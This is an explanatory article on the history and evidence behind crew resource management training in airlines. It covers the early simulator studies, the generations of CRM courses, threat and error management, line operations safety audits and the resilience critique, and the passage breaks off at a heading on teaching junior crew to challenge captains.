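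A 747 carrying enough fuel to cross the Atlantic is too heavy to land normally soon after take-off, so the crew had to dump fuel. They had to work out how much to dump and what the aircraft would weigh afterwards. One crew got the landing weight wrong by 100,000 pounds (about 45 tonnes), though any of its three members could have checked the calculation. Approach speed and stopping distance both depend on landing weight, so an error that large could send an aircraft off the end of a runway.

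The number of errors varied greatly from crew to crew, and the average rose on the harder leg. The increase was associated with the measures of vigilance and with the number of days since the pilots had last flown, but not with the rise in heart rate. Helmreich writes that crews who used all their resources effectively performed well, while those with poor communication and coordination made many errors. Shively and colleagues describe only a suggested correlation between the captain's style of leadership and communication and the crew's performance.

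This evidence was only suggestive. The crews were qualified on the aircraft and faced the same failures, so differences in the task can't explain why some coped and others didn't. But the relationships Ruffell Smith measured involved workload, vigilance and recent practice, and much of the argument about coordination rested on a close look at how individual crews had handled the flight. Some captains may also have both communicated well and made few errors because they were more able, in which case teaching a poor captain to communicate would help less than the comparison implies.

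Foushee and a colleague, K. L. Manos, later used the cockpit recordings from these flights for their analysis of commands and acknowledgements. They also found that crews who exchanged more observations about the state of the flight made fewer mistakes with the engines, fuel and hydraulics. In the crews with many errors, they heard more uncertainty, frustration and anger. Frustration could cause errors, but finding an error, such as a 45-tonne mistake, could also frustrate a crew. Counts taken over a whole flight don't show which came first.

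### The 1979 workshop

NASA presented its work to the airlines at a workshop called "Resource Management on the Flightdeck", held in San Francisco from 26 to 28 June 1979, less than three weeks after the NTSB adopted its report on United 173. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) describe it as a joint NASA and industry meeting on crew coordination and the use of all available resources. Researchers reported the accident review and Ruffell Smith's experiment. According to the 1999 history by Helmreich and colleagues, the research traced the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. The term "cockpit resource management" was also first used at this meeting, for training crews to make better use of one another.

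In his own paper, "Social Psychology on the Flight Deck", Helmreich argued that a crew's response depends on its members' personalities as well as the situation, and that the best way to assess it was to watch a full crew fly a full mission. Airlines normally tested pilots one at a time on set manoeuvres, which would not have revealed most of what Ruffell Smith had seen. Helmreich also discussed whether training could improve how crews responded. If personality accounted for much of the difference between crews, an airline might do better to select different captains than to train the ones it had.

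Many of the airlines represented at the workshop went home committed to developing new programmes on the interpersonal side of flying, though they signed no common plan. United introduced the first comprehensive American course in 1981. The research gave the airlines good reason to think that crews were failing at teamwork, but much less reason to think that classroom training could fix this, since neither the accident review nor the simulator study had involved training anyone. Ten years after the workshop, Helmreich and his co-authors remarked that people had frequently asked whether the training was effective.

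### Tired crews who knew each other

Foushee, Lauber and two colleagues published the most surprising of the follow-up studies in 1986, after the first courses had started. Like Ruffell Smith, they had begun with a different question. They wanted to know how much fatigue harmed crews on short-haul routes, where pilots fly several legs a day for days at a time.

Twenty volunteer crews of twin-engined jets flew a realistic trip in a simulator, with a mechanical fault that sharply raised the workload. Half arrived two or three hours after finishing a busy three-day run of flights, and the other half had had at least three days off. The crews who had just finished flying were significantly more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated their performance significantly better on several points that mattered for safety. They also talked to each other more.

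Foushee and his colleagues thought the difference came from whether the two pilots had recently flown together. Pilots who have just finished a three-day trip have usually spent it with each other, while pilots returning from days off may never have met. When the researchers regrouped the crews this way, familiarity explained the difference better than rest did, and tired pilots who knew each other's habits did better than rested pilots who didn't.

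Each group had only ten crews, so a single very bad flight makes up a tenth of a group's result. The study was designed to compare tired crews with rested ones, and the researchers did not randomly assign pilots to fly with a familiar or an unfamiliar colleague. Familiarity was therefore mixed with recent practice, because the tired pilots had been flying that same day. Ruffell Smith had already found that errors rose with the number of days since the last flight. The study also doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, since a rested familiar crew might have done better still.

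If Foushee and his colleagues were right about familiarity, the most direct response was to roster the same two pilots together for longer. Large airlines can do this only to a limited extent, because pilots bid for different trips, fall ill, take leave and run out of legal duty hours. Keeping pilots together might also make the authority gradient too flat. Training suited the airlines better because it was meant to teach two pilots who had met an hour before departure to work as though they had already spent three days together.

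## What were pilots taught, and why did many resist it at first?

United Airlines started work on its course in 1979, the year the NTSB reported on the loss of Flight 173. It worked with Scientific Methods, Inc., which used the Managerial Grid, a scheme for corporate managers that the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton had published in 1964. The grid gives managers separate scores from 1 to 9 for their concern for getting the job done and their concern for people. A captain who barks orders and never listens would score 9 and 1, while one who keeps everybody happy but neglects the flight would score 1 and 9. Blake and Mouton's ideal was 9 on both.

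In their 1999 history, Helmreich and colleagues sort CRM courses into "generations" and begin the first with United's 1981 course.

### United's seminar

United pilots began at home by reading a text written for crews and filling in questionnaires about what they considered good cockpit behaviour. They then attended a seminar in Denver that lasted nearly a week, according to the magazine Pro Pilot. The seminar included some lectures, but the pilots spent most of the time playing different crew members in imaginary cockpits.

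The seminar examined behaviour under five headings: inquiry, advocacy, conflict resolution, critique and decision making. Flight 173 shows why it helps to separate inquiry from advocacy. The first officer asked about the fuel three times (inquiry), but while there was still time to land, he never told the captain that they should (advocacy).

Carroll and Taggart reported in *Cockpit Resource Management* that by the end of the seminar, pilots' support for the most effective style had risen from about 75 percent of the maximum score to 88 percent. They also reported that the share of pilots who thought their own style was about as good as it could be had fallen from 84 percent to less than 30. Both worked for the joint venture through which United and Scientific Methods sold the course to other airlines. Their figures came from questionnaires, not from observing pilots in flight.

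### "Charm school"

Some pilots denounced the early courses as "charm school", or as attempts to manipulate their personalities. The first complaint had some basis, because first-generation courses relied heavily on psychological tests and general advice about leadership, and did not clearly define what a pilot should do in the cockpit. Many also used games that had nothing to do with aviation. In "Lost on the Moon", players rank a list of supplies by their importance for survival, usually first alone and then as a group. The group's list tends to be better than the average member's. The game shows that people can decide better together, but unlike a flight crew in an emergency, the players have no captain and no time pressure.

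Carroll and Taggart insisted that the training dealt with attitudes and behaviour, not personality. A pilot who had just taken a battery of tests and heard his colleagues discuss his style might not have seen the difference. At USAir, the consultant Robert Sellards used this kind of group pressure. He observed that a captain might ignore one colleague who called him an SOB, but if twenty did, he would start to wonder.

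USAir's first attempt at this training failed before it reached ordinary pilots. According to Fickes's *Captain Development Training at USAir*, the airline adapted a customer-relations course and showed it to 16 supervisory pilots and the pilots' union, but it met "a sea of criticism". Fickes blamed its vague philosophising, which he thought technically minded pilots would not accept. He then hired Sellards, who had taught medical students, and sent him to ride in the cockpit, where on his first day he rode through the same cold front three times and ended up in Providence instead of Newark.

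The new three-day course was for pilots about to become captains, because Fickes expected captains with thirty years' experience to be very hard to win over. It combined company procedures, a managerial grid and discussion of accidents. Pilots marked their own self-assessment tests, and the airline kept no profiles of them. Fickes noticed that pilots could at first have trouble seeing how the material applied to the cockpit. But they quickly saw its use with their wives and teenage children, and he found that they soon applied it to flying too.

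Authority was another reason for the resistance. Albright, the pilot behind the Code 7700 site, quotes Robert Gandt's history of Pan Am, in which the captains of the 1930s flying boats held the title "Master of Ocean Flying Boats" and did as they saw fit. After a run of Boeing 707 crashes, the FAA inspected the airline in 1974, and Pan Am adopted a "crew concept" that let copilots and engineers speak up. Gandt writes that the old captains saw this as anarchy.

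Some later captains had the same worry. *CRM Vectors 2007* (Beneigh and Hubbard, 2007) describes airline captains at a symposium that year who were convinced that their command authority was eroding, and who complained of challenges from first officers, cabin crew, dispatchers and ground staff. Other pilots felt that the training had strengthened their authority. A corporate pilot told the consultant Tony Brunetti that it had enhanced his because the others now felt comfortable offering information and no longer had to be aggressive about it.

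### From managers to teams

By the time NASA held a second industry workshop in 1986, a new generation of courses was appearing, and Delta Air Lines' course was typical. Its modules dealt more directly with flying, covering how to brief a crew, build a team, keep track of the aircraft's situation, manage stress, make decisions and break a chain of errors before it led to an accident.

In July 1987, Delta pilots landed in the wrong city, landed on the wrong runway, and shut down both engines of a twin-engined jet while taking off from Los Angeles. Another crew strayed 60 miles off course over the Atlantic and nearly hit a jumbo jet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Faults Delta Pilots, Cites Lapses of Discipline in Cockpit*. The FAA reviewed the airline's cockpits and found in November 1988 that crews still had trouble coordinating and that Delta had not fully carried out much of its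 response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

Pilots generally accepted these courses more readily than the first ones. But many still included the games, and pilots still complained of "psycho-babble". They particularly disliked the word "synergy", which Carroll and Taggart had used for the idea that a crew working well together can find a better solution than any one member could alone.

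In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics, and many taught pilots and cabin crew together. They also added modules on cockpit automation and the duties of a newly promoted captain. Flight 173 illustrates the case for joint classes, because its captain never told the flight attendants how long they had to prepare. The 2007 symposium recommended teaching cabin crew to ask a fixed set of questions in an emergency, including where the aircraft would land, how much time they had and whether they would have to evacuate. But a course for both mechanics and captains tends to be less specific. Helmreich and colleagues supported joint training but suspected that this third generation of training had diluted the original aim of reducing human error.

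### Practising a whole flight

Classroom courses can teach pilots what to say without giving them practice in saying it under pressure. Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) was meant to provide that practice. The "line" is an airline's ordinary scheduled flying. In LOFT, a full crew flies a complete trip in a simulator, from the paperwork to the parking stand, while an instructor introduces problems. In a traditional simulator session, a pilot might instead practise an engine failure on take-off, then reset the simulator and repeat it.

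Suppose two pilots are half an hour into a ninety-minute flight when one of the two engine-driven generators fails. Following the checklist, they try to start the small auxiliary engine in the tail as a replacement, but it will not start. The aircraft now has only one main source of electricity, and under the checklist they must land at the nearest suitable airport. One airport is 15 minutes away, with a short runway and a thunderstorm approaching. Another is 35 minutes away in clear weather. A flight attendant calls about a sick passenger, and the controller wants a decision.

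Neither airport is clearly the better choice. The instructor plays the controller, the dispatcher and the flight attendant, and does not help the crew decide. The exercise tests whether one pilot keeps flying while the other gathers information, whether the first officer mentions the short runway, and whether the captain asks before choosing. If the crew choose badly, the simulator keeps running and they have to deal with the result.

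At United, each crew flew two such flights as part of its regular refresher training, and the simulator recorded them on videotape. The crew watched and discussed the tape with no instructor or examiner to criticise them, and the airline then erased it. Carroll and Taggart believed this won pilots over because nobody could use the tape against them.

Sellards thought the simulator unnecessary, since people apply classroom lessons in real life every day. Fickes's observation that USAir pilots soon used their training in the cockpit fits this view, although it was only his impression. LOFT also depends on surprise, and airlines have a limited stock of scenarios. *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990) reported an early survey in which about 20 percent of participants already knew something about their scenario, and a third of those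 thought this had made the session less valuable.

### The Advanced Qualification Program

The fourth generation made CRM part of learning to fly a particular aircraft. In 1990 the FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary alternative to its standard training rules. *Cockpit Resource Management* (Brunetti, 1990) explains why it appealed to airlines. The old rules prescribed hours and manoeuvres, including some manoeuvres that new aircraft could not perform. Under the new programme, an airline could design its own training and continue it until the pilot was proficient. The FAA expected this to save large airlines more than $7 million.

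In return, an airline had to give every flight crew both CRM and LOFT. It had to analyse the training needs for each aircraft type, including the human side of each task, and train its examiners to judge crews as well as individuals. Crews then took a graded version of LOFT, called line operational evaluation. Grading showed whether a crew could work together, but crews lost the protection United had given them by erasing the tapes. Helmreich and colleagues pointed out that a crew who coordinate well while an examiner is watching may not do so on an ordinary flight.

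Several airlines also wrote CRM behaviour into their checklists so that crews would consider their "bottom lines" before acting. On Flight 173, a bottom line might have been a fuel figure at which the crew stopped working on the landing gear and started the approach, even if the cabin wasn't ready.

### The pilots it did not reach

Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues surveyed pilots' attitudes to flight-deck management before and after the seminar, using secret code numbers to match each person's answers. Attitudes improved strongly on average, but some pilots' attitudes worsened, which the researchers called a "boomerang" effect.

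| What the questions covered | Airline (1,371 people) | US Air Force transport crews (882 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | 2.8% moved the wrong way | 10.9% |
| Command responsibility | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Effects of stress and fatigue | 14.9% | 16.8% |

Some of this may be noise, because people seldom give the same answers to a questionnaire twice. But the pilots whose attitudes worsened also found the course less useful and were less likely to expect to change their behaviour, which suggests that many really did reject it. In these figures, rejection was a minority response, but they come from the late 1980s, after airlines had improved the earliest courses.

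In their 1991 paper *Outcomes of crew resource management training*, Helmreich and John Wilhelm traced the reaction to personality and group dynamics. The 1990 evaluation had already found that the training seemed, at least initially, to best suit ambitious pilots with good interpersonal skills. If so, the captains it was designed for may have benefited least. The mood of the class also seemed to matter, since different classes gave very different ratings to the same instructors teaching the same material.

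In 1999, Helmreich and colleagues reported that every airline had a few pilots who rejected CRM and that any chief pilot could name them. Their coworkers called them "Boomerangs", "Cowboys" or, in Australia, "Drongos". Extra training had not been particularly effective with them.

At two large US airlines, pilots' acceptance of basic CRM ideas slipped after the first course, even though they took refresher courses. Helmreich and colleagues found this by comparing attitudes before the first course, just after it and again in 1994. The researchers could only guess why. Managers might not have supported the training, the senior pilots who check others in flight might not have reinforced it, or courses for the whole workforce might have become too general.

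Helmreich and colleagues also suspected that pilots had forgotten what the training was for. When asked what CRM was, crews typically answered, "Training to make us work together better." That was true, but it left out the purpose, which was to reduce errors. They therefore built a fifth generation of the training around managing error.

### From advice to legal duty

The FAA's 1979 bulletin was only advice, and by 1985 just four US airlines had full programmes: United, Continental, Pan Am and People Express.

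Pressure grew after Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed on take-off from Detroit in August 1987. According to Brunetti, both pilots had done their last simulator training and checks as individuals, and their last CRM training had been three and a half hours of ground school in 1983. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) asked every airline operating under Part 121, the US rules for large carriers, to include simulator or aircraft exercises in which whole crews practised working together. The same month, a joint task force of government and industry asked the FAA to make CRM training compulsory.

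CRM training became a legal requirement a decade later. From 19 March 1998, federal regulations barred Part 121 airlines from using pilots who had not completed approved initial CRM training. The same rule covered flight attendants and dispatchers a year later. Operators under Part 135, which covers smaller charter and commuter flights, had until 22 March 2013 to train their pilots and flight attendants.

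Smaller operators arguably needed CRM training more. Brunetti reported 0.83 accidents involving poor cockpit coordination for every 10 million instrument flights by Part 121 airlines, against 4.73 for Part 135 carriers in the 1980s, nearly six times the rate. These rates are based on only 14 and 15 accidents over twenty years, and the FAA later moved many commuter airlines under the large-airline rules. But the 2007 symposium found that many Part 135 operators had no well-defined CRM programme.

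European authorities already required CRM training when the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its standards in December 2015. The revision added the management of startle and surprise, and resilience, which means adapting and continuing to perform when events do not match any plan. Pollitt and colleagues trace much of this change to Air France Flight 447, which stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable. The new standards are part of EASA's "acceptable means of compliance", which are not binding law. An airline may propose another method if it shows that the method meets the regulation.

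### Courses today

Pollitt and colleagues, some of whom are airline captains and CRM trainers, doubt that the history divides neatly into generations and describe "a slow, piecemeal evolution". The 1999 history supports them, since it reports that second-generation courses were still in use. United's first-generation programme also had whole-flight simulator exercises, and by 1986 the airline had built CRM into promotion training and annual checks, years before the fourth generation supposedly began. The generations are useful for tracking which ideas were new, but not what most pilots were learning at a given time.

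Two more recent methods continue the move away from separate classes. In competency-based training, instructors assess general abilities such as communication, workload management and problem solving, whatever has gone wrong with the aircraft. Evidence-based training uses reports, observations and training records to decide what crews should practise. If an airline's reports show that crews often arrive too high and too fast at a particular airport, it can have them practise that approach in the simulator. Pollitt and colleagues cite research suggesting that varied and unpredictable scenarios prepare crews better for unexpected events than fixed ones.

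Many courses fall well short of this. The same review describes CRM reduced to a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides, passive lectures or e-learning that pilots complete alone, with no chance to practise questioning a captain. Pollitt and colleagues did not count such courses, and their evidence comes largely from trainers, industry critics and their own experience, so the size of the problem is unknown.

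The law may contribute to this. Regulators keep adding topics, often after accidents, but say little about what to teach under each one. Large airlines can employ psychologists and training specialists to work that out, while smaller ones often hire outside trainers. Regulators don't have to oversee those trainers directly, so an airline without the staff to write a course has to judge whether the one it bought is any good.

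## How do threat and error management and line audits work?

The fifth generation of CRM training assumed that every crew makes mistakes. In their 1999 history, Helmreich and colleagues called human error "ubiquitous and inevitable" and treated it as a source of information for airlines. In this approach, pilots brief, cross-check and question one another to keep small mistakes from becoming accidents, and getting along matters because it helps them do this work. The researchers wanted a reason for the training that pilots in any country could accept, including the few who rejected CRM outright, and even a captain who dismisses advice about his personality can't easily claim that he never makes mistakes.

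Helmreich's group drew heavily on James Reason, a British psychologist who studied how organisations contribute to industrial disasters. Reason regarded error as a normal by-product of human thinking, so he advised organisations to build several layers of defence instead of relying on people to be perfect. The group described CRM as three such layers. A crew tries to avoid errors, trap the ones it makes before they take effect, and mitigate the consequences of any it fails to trap.

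Many pilots did not think they needed these defences. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues drew on answers from more than 15,000 pilots in over twenty countries, and found that pilots widely believed they could withstand fatigue and that an emergency did not impair their decisions. One pilot told a CRM class, "Checklists are for the lame and weak." Helmreich's group therefore wanted the new courses to teach the limits of human performance, including the effects of fatigue and overload.

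### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

The researchers soon decided that an error told them little unless they also knew the conditions in which the crew had made it. They added those conditions to the scheme, and the result was threat and error management (TEM). Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, compare it to defensive driving, which teaches motorists to reduce risk and assumes they can already handle a car. The model has three central terms:

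- A threat is an event or error that the crew did not cause, that makes the flight more complex, and that needs the crew's attention to keep the flight safe.
- An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended, and that reduces the safety margin.
- An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from crew error and clearly reduces the safety margin.

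On United 173, the broken landing-gear joint was a threat, the crew's failure to track the fuel was an error, and the nearly empty tanks were an undesired aircraft state. Mistakes by people outside the crew also count as threats. If a dispatcher records the wrong fuel load, for example, the crew still has to catch it.

The early audits sorted errors into five kinds. Intentional non-compliance means knowingly breaking a rule, such as running a checklist from memory. Procedural errors are failed attempts to follow the rules, such as accidentally skipping an item. Communication errors include reading a clearance back incorrectly to a controller. Proficiency errors come from a lack of knowledge or flying skill, and operational decision errors are choices that no rule covers but that add unnecessary risk. Reason kept deliberate violations separate from errors, but Helmreich's group included them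 because pilots usually meant only to save time or skip a step that seemed pointless.

A crew can trap an error, make it worse, or fail to respond because nobody noticed it or because somebody let it pass. The error may then have no effect, lead to another error, or put the aircraft in an undesired state. On one flight, a first officer ran the after-take-off checklist from memory. The captain noticed and said nothing, and the first officer forgot to raise the landing gear. The crew can still recover from an undesired state, but according to SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations*, this is largely the last opportunity to avoid an unsafe outcome.

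### One wrong waypoint

Helmreich's group illustrated the three defences with an aircraft that flies into high ground because a pilot entered the wrong waypoint, a named position that the flight computer uses to steer. Suppose two pilots are descending through cloud at night towards an airport in a valley. A ridge higher than the aircraft lies four nautical miles to the left of their route, a threat the crew can see on the chart. Then the controller gives them a different approach, which is a threat they did not expect. The pilot monitoring enters the new route and, from a list of similar names, picks a wrong waypoint that lies 30 degrees to the left of the correct track.

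At 240 knots, the aircraft covers four nautical miles a minute. Flying 30 degrees off track, it moves two miles to the left every minute, so it will reach the ridge in two minutes.

A briefing can help prevent errors before either pilot types anything. If the pilot flying has pointed out the ridge and said the next turn should be to the right, the pilot monitoring is less likely to choose a point on the left. The pilots can also agree in advance to ask the controller for more time if the approach changes late. If it does change, they need to brief again, because their first briefing covered the old approach.

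The pilot flying cross-checks the new waypoint against the chart after the entry and before the computer acts on it. Checking the name alone may not reveal the mistake, because the names are similar, but the course on the screen will differ from the charted course by 30 degrees. If the pilot flying only glances at the screen and agrees, the aircraft turns left and enters an undesired state.

The pilots can now catch the mistake only by monitoring their position. Both expected a right turn, so a left turn should make one of them ask why. A study published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) supported a model in which people detect errors through a mismatch between what they expect and what happens. If a pilot notices after 30 seconds, the aircraft is still three miles from the ridge, but after 90 seconds it is only one mile away.

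Merritt and Klinect advise crews to recover first and analyse the causes later. The pilots should disconnect the autopilot, turn away from the ridge and climb, and only then look for the wrong entry. They give the example of a crew that has programmed an approach to the wrong one of two parallel runways. Flying the approach to the correct runway by hand saves the time the crew would otherwise spend on the computer.

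Three defences may give less protection than expected if the same event weakens all of them. If each independently missed one error in ten, only one error in a thousand would get past all three. But the late change of approach that led to the wrong entry also leaves less time for the briefing, the check and the monitoring. If the rush makes each defence miss half the errors, still independently, one in eight gets past all three.

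Observers have recorded milder versions of this on ordinary flights. A first officer entered a wrong waypoint before departure, and the crew caught it in the cross-check. On another flight, the captain pressed the altitude-hold button twice, which turned the function on and then off, and the crew did not notice. The aircraft flew through its assigned 22,000 feet before the captain noticed and brought it back.

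### Riding along on normal flights

Simulators and check flights could not show airlines how often such things happened, because pilots tend to follow the rules when an examiner is watching. According to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), managers at Delta wanted to know in 1994 whether pilots used their CRM training on ordinary flights. Within three months, observers from the airline and Helmreich's group at the University of Texas had ridden on more than 450 scheduled flights. In 1996 the Texas group carried out the first audit of threats and errors, at Continental Airlines, and named the method the line operations safety audit (LOSA).

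Most observers are ordinary pilots from the airline, joined by instructors, safety staff and usually two or three retired pilots from elsewhere. Management and the pilots' union each list candidates, and the airline invites those on both lists. The observers train for five days, including two practice flights, and then compare their coding. They sit in a spare cockpit seat and keep quiet unless they see a safety concern. Writing up one flight can take three or four hours, so the organisers try to limit each observer to 15 flights.

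The method depends on crews believing that nobody will punish them. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse an observer, who then finds another flight and asks no questions. Management and the union must agree in writing that the airline will not use the data for discipline. According to ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations civil aviation agency, none of the Texas group's more than 6,000 observations had been used to discipline a pilot. That figure comes from the programme's promoters, but a single public breach would probably have ended pilots' cooperation.

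On the standard form, the observer describes each phase of the flight and what the crew did well or badly. The observer also rates CRM behaviour and notes whether the final approach met the airline's limits for speed, height and configuration. Separate worksheets list every threat and error, how the crew responded and what happened next. During a quiet part of the flight, the observer asks the pilots how they would improve safety.

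Analysts then read the accounts and check the coding. Three to five airline representatives join them to compare the data with the airline's manuals. If an observer has recorded an error because a crew missed a spoken callout that the manual does not require, the group deletes it.

The airline receives a report of about 60 pages, a log of every threat and error, and the written account of each flight without the observer's name. The report compares the airline's fleets with one another and the airline with unnamed competitors. ICAO advises the report's writers to describe the problems and leave the solutions to the airline. The airline can repeat the audit after two or three years.

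### What the observers recorded

Between July 1997 and November 1998, Helmreich's group audited a commuter airline and two major airlines, covering a little over 300 flights. Crews faced an average of 1.91 threats and made an average of 1.84 errors per flight, and they made at least one error on 64 percent of flights. The researchers called an error "consequential" if it led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state.

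| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share of that kind that became consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional non-compliance | 54% | 2% |
| Procedural | 29% | 23% |
| Communication | 6% | 13% |
| Operational decision | 6% | 43% |
| Proficiency | 5% | 69% |

Multiplying the columns gives about 15 consequential errors in every 100, nearly half of them procedural. Helmreich's group concluded that pilots showed good judgement about which rules they could safely break. But a checklist usually makes no difference unless a crew has forgotten something, so the low figure for one flight does not mean that habitually skipping checklists is safe.

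The three airlines were very different.

| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats per flight | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors per flight | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors that became consequential | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Consequential errors per flight (calculated) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Airline C's crews made the most errors per flight, but Airline B's crews made far more errors that led to further trouble, about one on every second flight. A manager who looked only at errors per flight would miss this difference.

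Merritt and Klinect's later figures come from a much larger set of 4,532 flights, which observers recorded in 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Crews met an average of 4.2 threats and made about three errors per flight. They mishandled roughly a tenth of the threats, and about 25 percent of their errors became consequential. A third of flights had at least one undesired aircraft state, most often a wrongly set system. About 30 percent of those states began with a mishandled threat.

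Crews missed, or noticed but did not act on, about 45 percent of their errors in total. Only 25 percent of errors became consequential, so at least 20 percent of all errors went uncorrected and did no further harm. This happened because the system tolerated the mistake or the crew was lucky.

Crews flew an unstable approach, outside the airline's limits, on 5 percent of flights. They abandoned the landing in only 5 percent of those cases, or about 11 times in the whole collection. According to Merritt and Klinect, most of the others continued knowing they were outside the limits. This finding is especially useful to an airline because pilots make this decision repeatedly and a simulator check would rarely reveal it.

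Merritt and Klinect also report that crews who planned for possible problems mishandled fewer threats, and that crews who monitored and cross-checked well made fewer errors. Both patterns fit the theory. But the same observer recorded the errors and rated the teamwork, so observers may have rated teamwork too highly on flights that went smoothly.

### What Continental changed

Continental's 1996 audit showed that crews had trouble with checklists and that the airline had no clear guidance on when to abandon an approach. The airline set up committees from flight operations, ground operations, training and safety to work on these problems. It also put every pilot through a one-day course on threats and errors, which included the audit results.

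Continental repeated the audit in 2000. Captain Don Gunther, a Continental manager, reported that crews used checklists better and flew 70 percent fewer approaches outside the airline's limits. ICAO had endorsed LOSA in 1999, and the Texas researchers presented Continental's experience as proof that the method worked.

Some improvement is plausible, since the airline had identified a particular fault and then measured it again. But Continental had no comparison group and had changed both its training and its organisation, so the audits can't separate the effect of the course from that of clearer guidance. The number of flights also matters, because at the later average of 5 percent, an audit of 200 flights would find about ten unstable approaches, and a 70 percent fall would leave three. Gunther's figure is best read as one airline's account of its own improvement.

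### Errors without blame

An airline can also learn about errors from its pilots' own reports, if pilots trust it enough to write them. Helmreich's group argued that managers should treat errors as inevitable and not punish them, except when pilots broke rules deliberately. American Airlines set up a confidential reporting programme with its pilots' union and the FAA, which promised protection from regulatory penalties for many kinds of incident. Pilots sent in nearly 6,000 reports in two years. A team from all three organisations reviewed each report and told the pilot what it planned to do.

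Pilots' reports show where trouble occurs, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. According to ICAO, crews seldom report shortcuts that everyone around them takes. Line audits can show how often problems occur because observers record uneventful flights too. Flight data recorders can provide precise speeds and heights for many more flights, but not the reason a crew was too high or too fast.

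The audits also count deliberate violations as errors, along with honest mistakes. More than half the errors in the 1997–98 audits were deliberate, and pilots committed them in front of observers who had promised not to identify the crews. Managers can read an account of each violation but can't tell which crew committed it. Helmreich's group suggested that a high total may mean the airline has too many procedures or overly complicated ones, in which case disciplining individual pilots would not address the cause.

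### Objections to the counts

Pilots may behave better when someone is watching, and the Texas researchers worried from the start that observers would see only "angel performance". They pointed out in response that observers often saw crews break rules. In one fleet, many crews failed to complete their checklists or didn't use them at all, which neither the airline's check flights nor FAA inspections had revealed. But crews may still have behaved better than usual, so the published error rates are probably too low. Observers also missed some errors while they rested on long flights.

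A change in pilots' trust could also distort a comparison between two audits. If pilots relax more around observers during the second audit, an airline that has improved may appear to have got worse.

The counts also depend on who classifies the errors. ICAO's rules for observers count any decision that "unnecessarily increases risk to flight safety" as an error, and two experienced pilots can disagree about that. The categories have changed as well. Merritt and Klinect use three main kinds of error (aircraft handling, procedural and communication) in place of the earlier five. The rise from 1.84 errors per flight to three may therefore reflect different airlines, observers or coding, and can't show that crews got worse.

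Training, shared definitions and data review make the coding more consistent, especially for plain facts such as whether a pilot set the wrong altitude. To find out how much judgement affects the other codes, researchers would need to have two observers code the same flight independently, then compare their lists. An airline that keeps its method the same can still use its own figures to find weak points, but rankings of different airlines need more caution.

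### The resilience critique

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University in Sweden, and Johan Lundström argued in *From threat and error management (TEM) to resilience* (2006) that threats and errors do not exist "out there" for a crew to find and manage. One pilot may see an emergency where another sees an ordinary day, and the captain's view may prevail because of rank. They called it "useless" to count how many threats and errors a crew had managed, partly because a poor decision can still end well.

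In one of his examples, a captain went to rest after telling his first and second officers to wake him if anything happened. When a mechanical problem developed, the first officer dealt with it without waking him and was pleased with the result. The captain was furious because he could no longer trust the first officer to call him. An audit might record the problem as a threat that the crew handled successfully, although the first officer had ignored a clear instruction and excluded the person responsible for the aircraft.

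Dekker also argued that no training can anticipate every problem. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a three-engined DC-10, broke apart and cut all the hydraulic lines that worked the flight controls. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and many of the people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Dekker called this kind of adaptation "resilience", a term European regulators later wrote into their CRM standards. Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, later called the study of how people make things go right "Safety-II", in contrast to "Safety-I", which tries to reduce the number of things that go wrong.

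The criticism that TEM assumes threats are foreseeable is only partly fair. ICAO's version explicitly includes sudden threats that a crew cannot brief in advance, and Merritt and Klinect tell pilots to accept that something will go wrong, even though they cannot know what or when. The criticism applies more to training in which an instructor checks whether the crew spotted the threats on a prepared list. LOSA shares some of the aims of Safety-II, since its observers study successful flights and ICAO wants airlines to learn from good performance.

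Dekker suggested other things for instructors to look for:

- whether a crew will accept a small loss for more safety, for example by leaving the take-off queue for another dose of de-icing fluid
- whether the pilots keep discussing risk when everything looks safe
- whether they treat past success as proof that the same choice will work again
- whether the captain says in the approach briefing that the first officer may take over if the approach becomes unstable

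These are useful questions, but they don't solve the problem of judgement that Dekker found in TEM. An instructor rating whether a crew has become complacent has even more room for interpretation than an observer recording a missed checklist. Dekker's evidence came from cases in flight instruction, and he did not test whether crews trained this way handled surprises better.

Airlines can combine the two approaches. For example, an audit could show that crews rarely abandon unstable approaches, and instructors could then use the simulator to explore why a first officer finds it hard to take over. In *Resilience Engineering's Synergy with Threat and Error Management*, Mizzi and McCarthy (2023) proposed a model that joins them. ICAO has made TEM training compulsory for airline crews on international flights. The audits remain voluntary, and according to an online reference article, *Line Operations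 Safety Audit (LOSA)*, nobody reliably knows how many airlines still conduct them.

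## How are junior crew members taught to challenge a captain, and do they?

Threat and error management works only if the pilot who notices a mistake mentions it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Psychological Safety on the Flight Deck* points out that the model assumes pilots always speak up, admit mistakes and ask for help, and argues that they do not always do so. Airlines teach several techniques to make speaking up more likely, some for junior pilots and others for captains, who have to be willing to hear a challenge.

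### Before anything goes wrong

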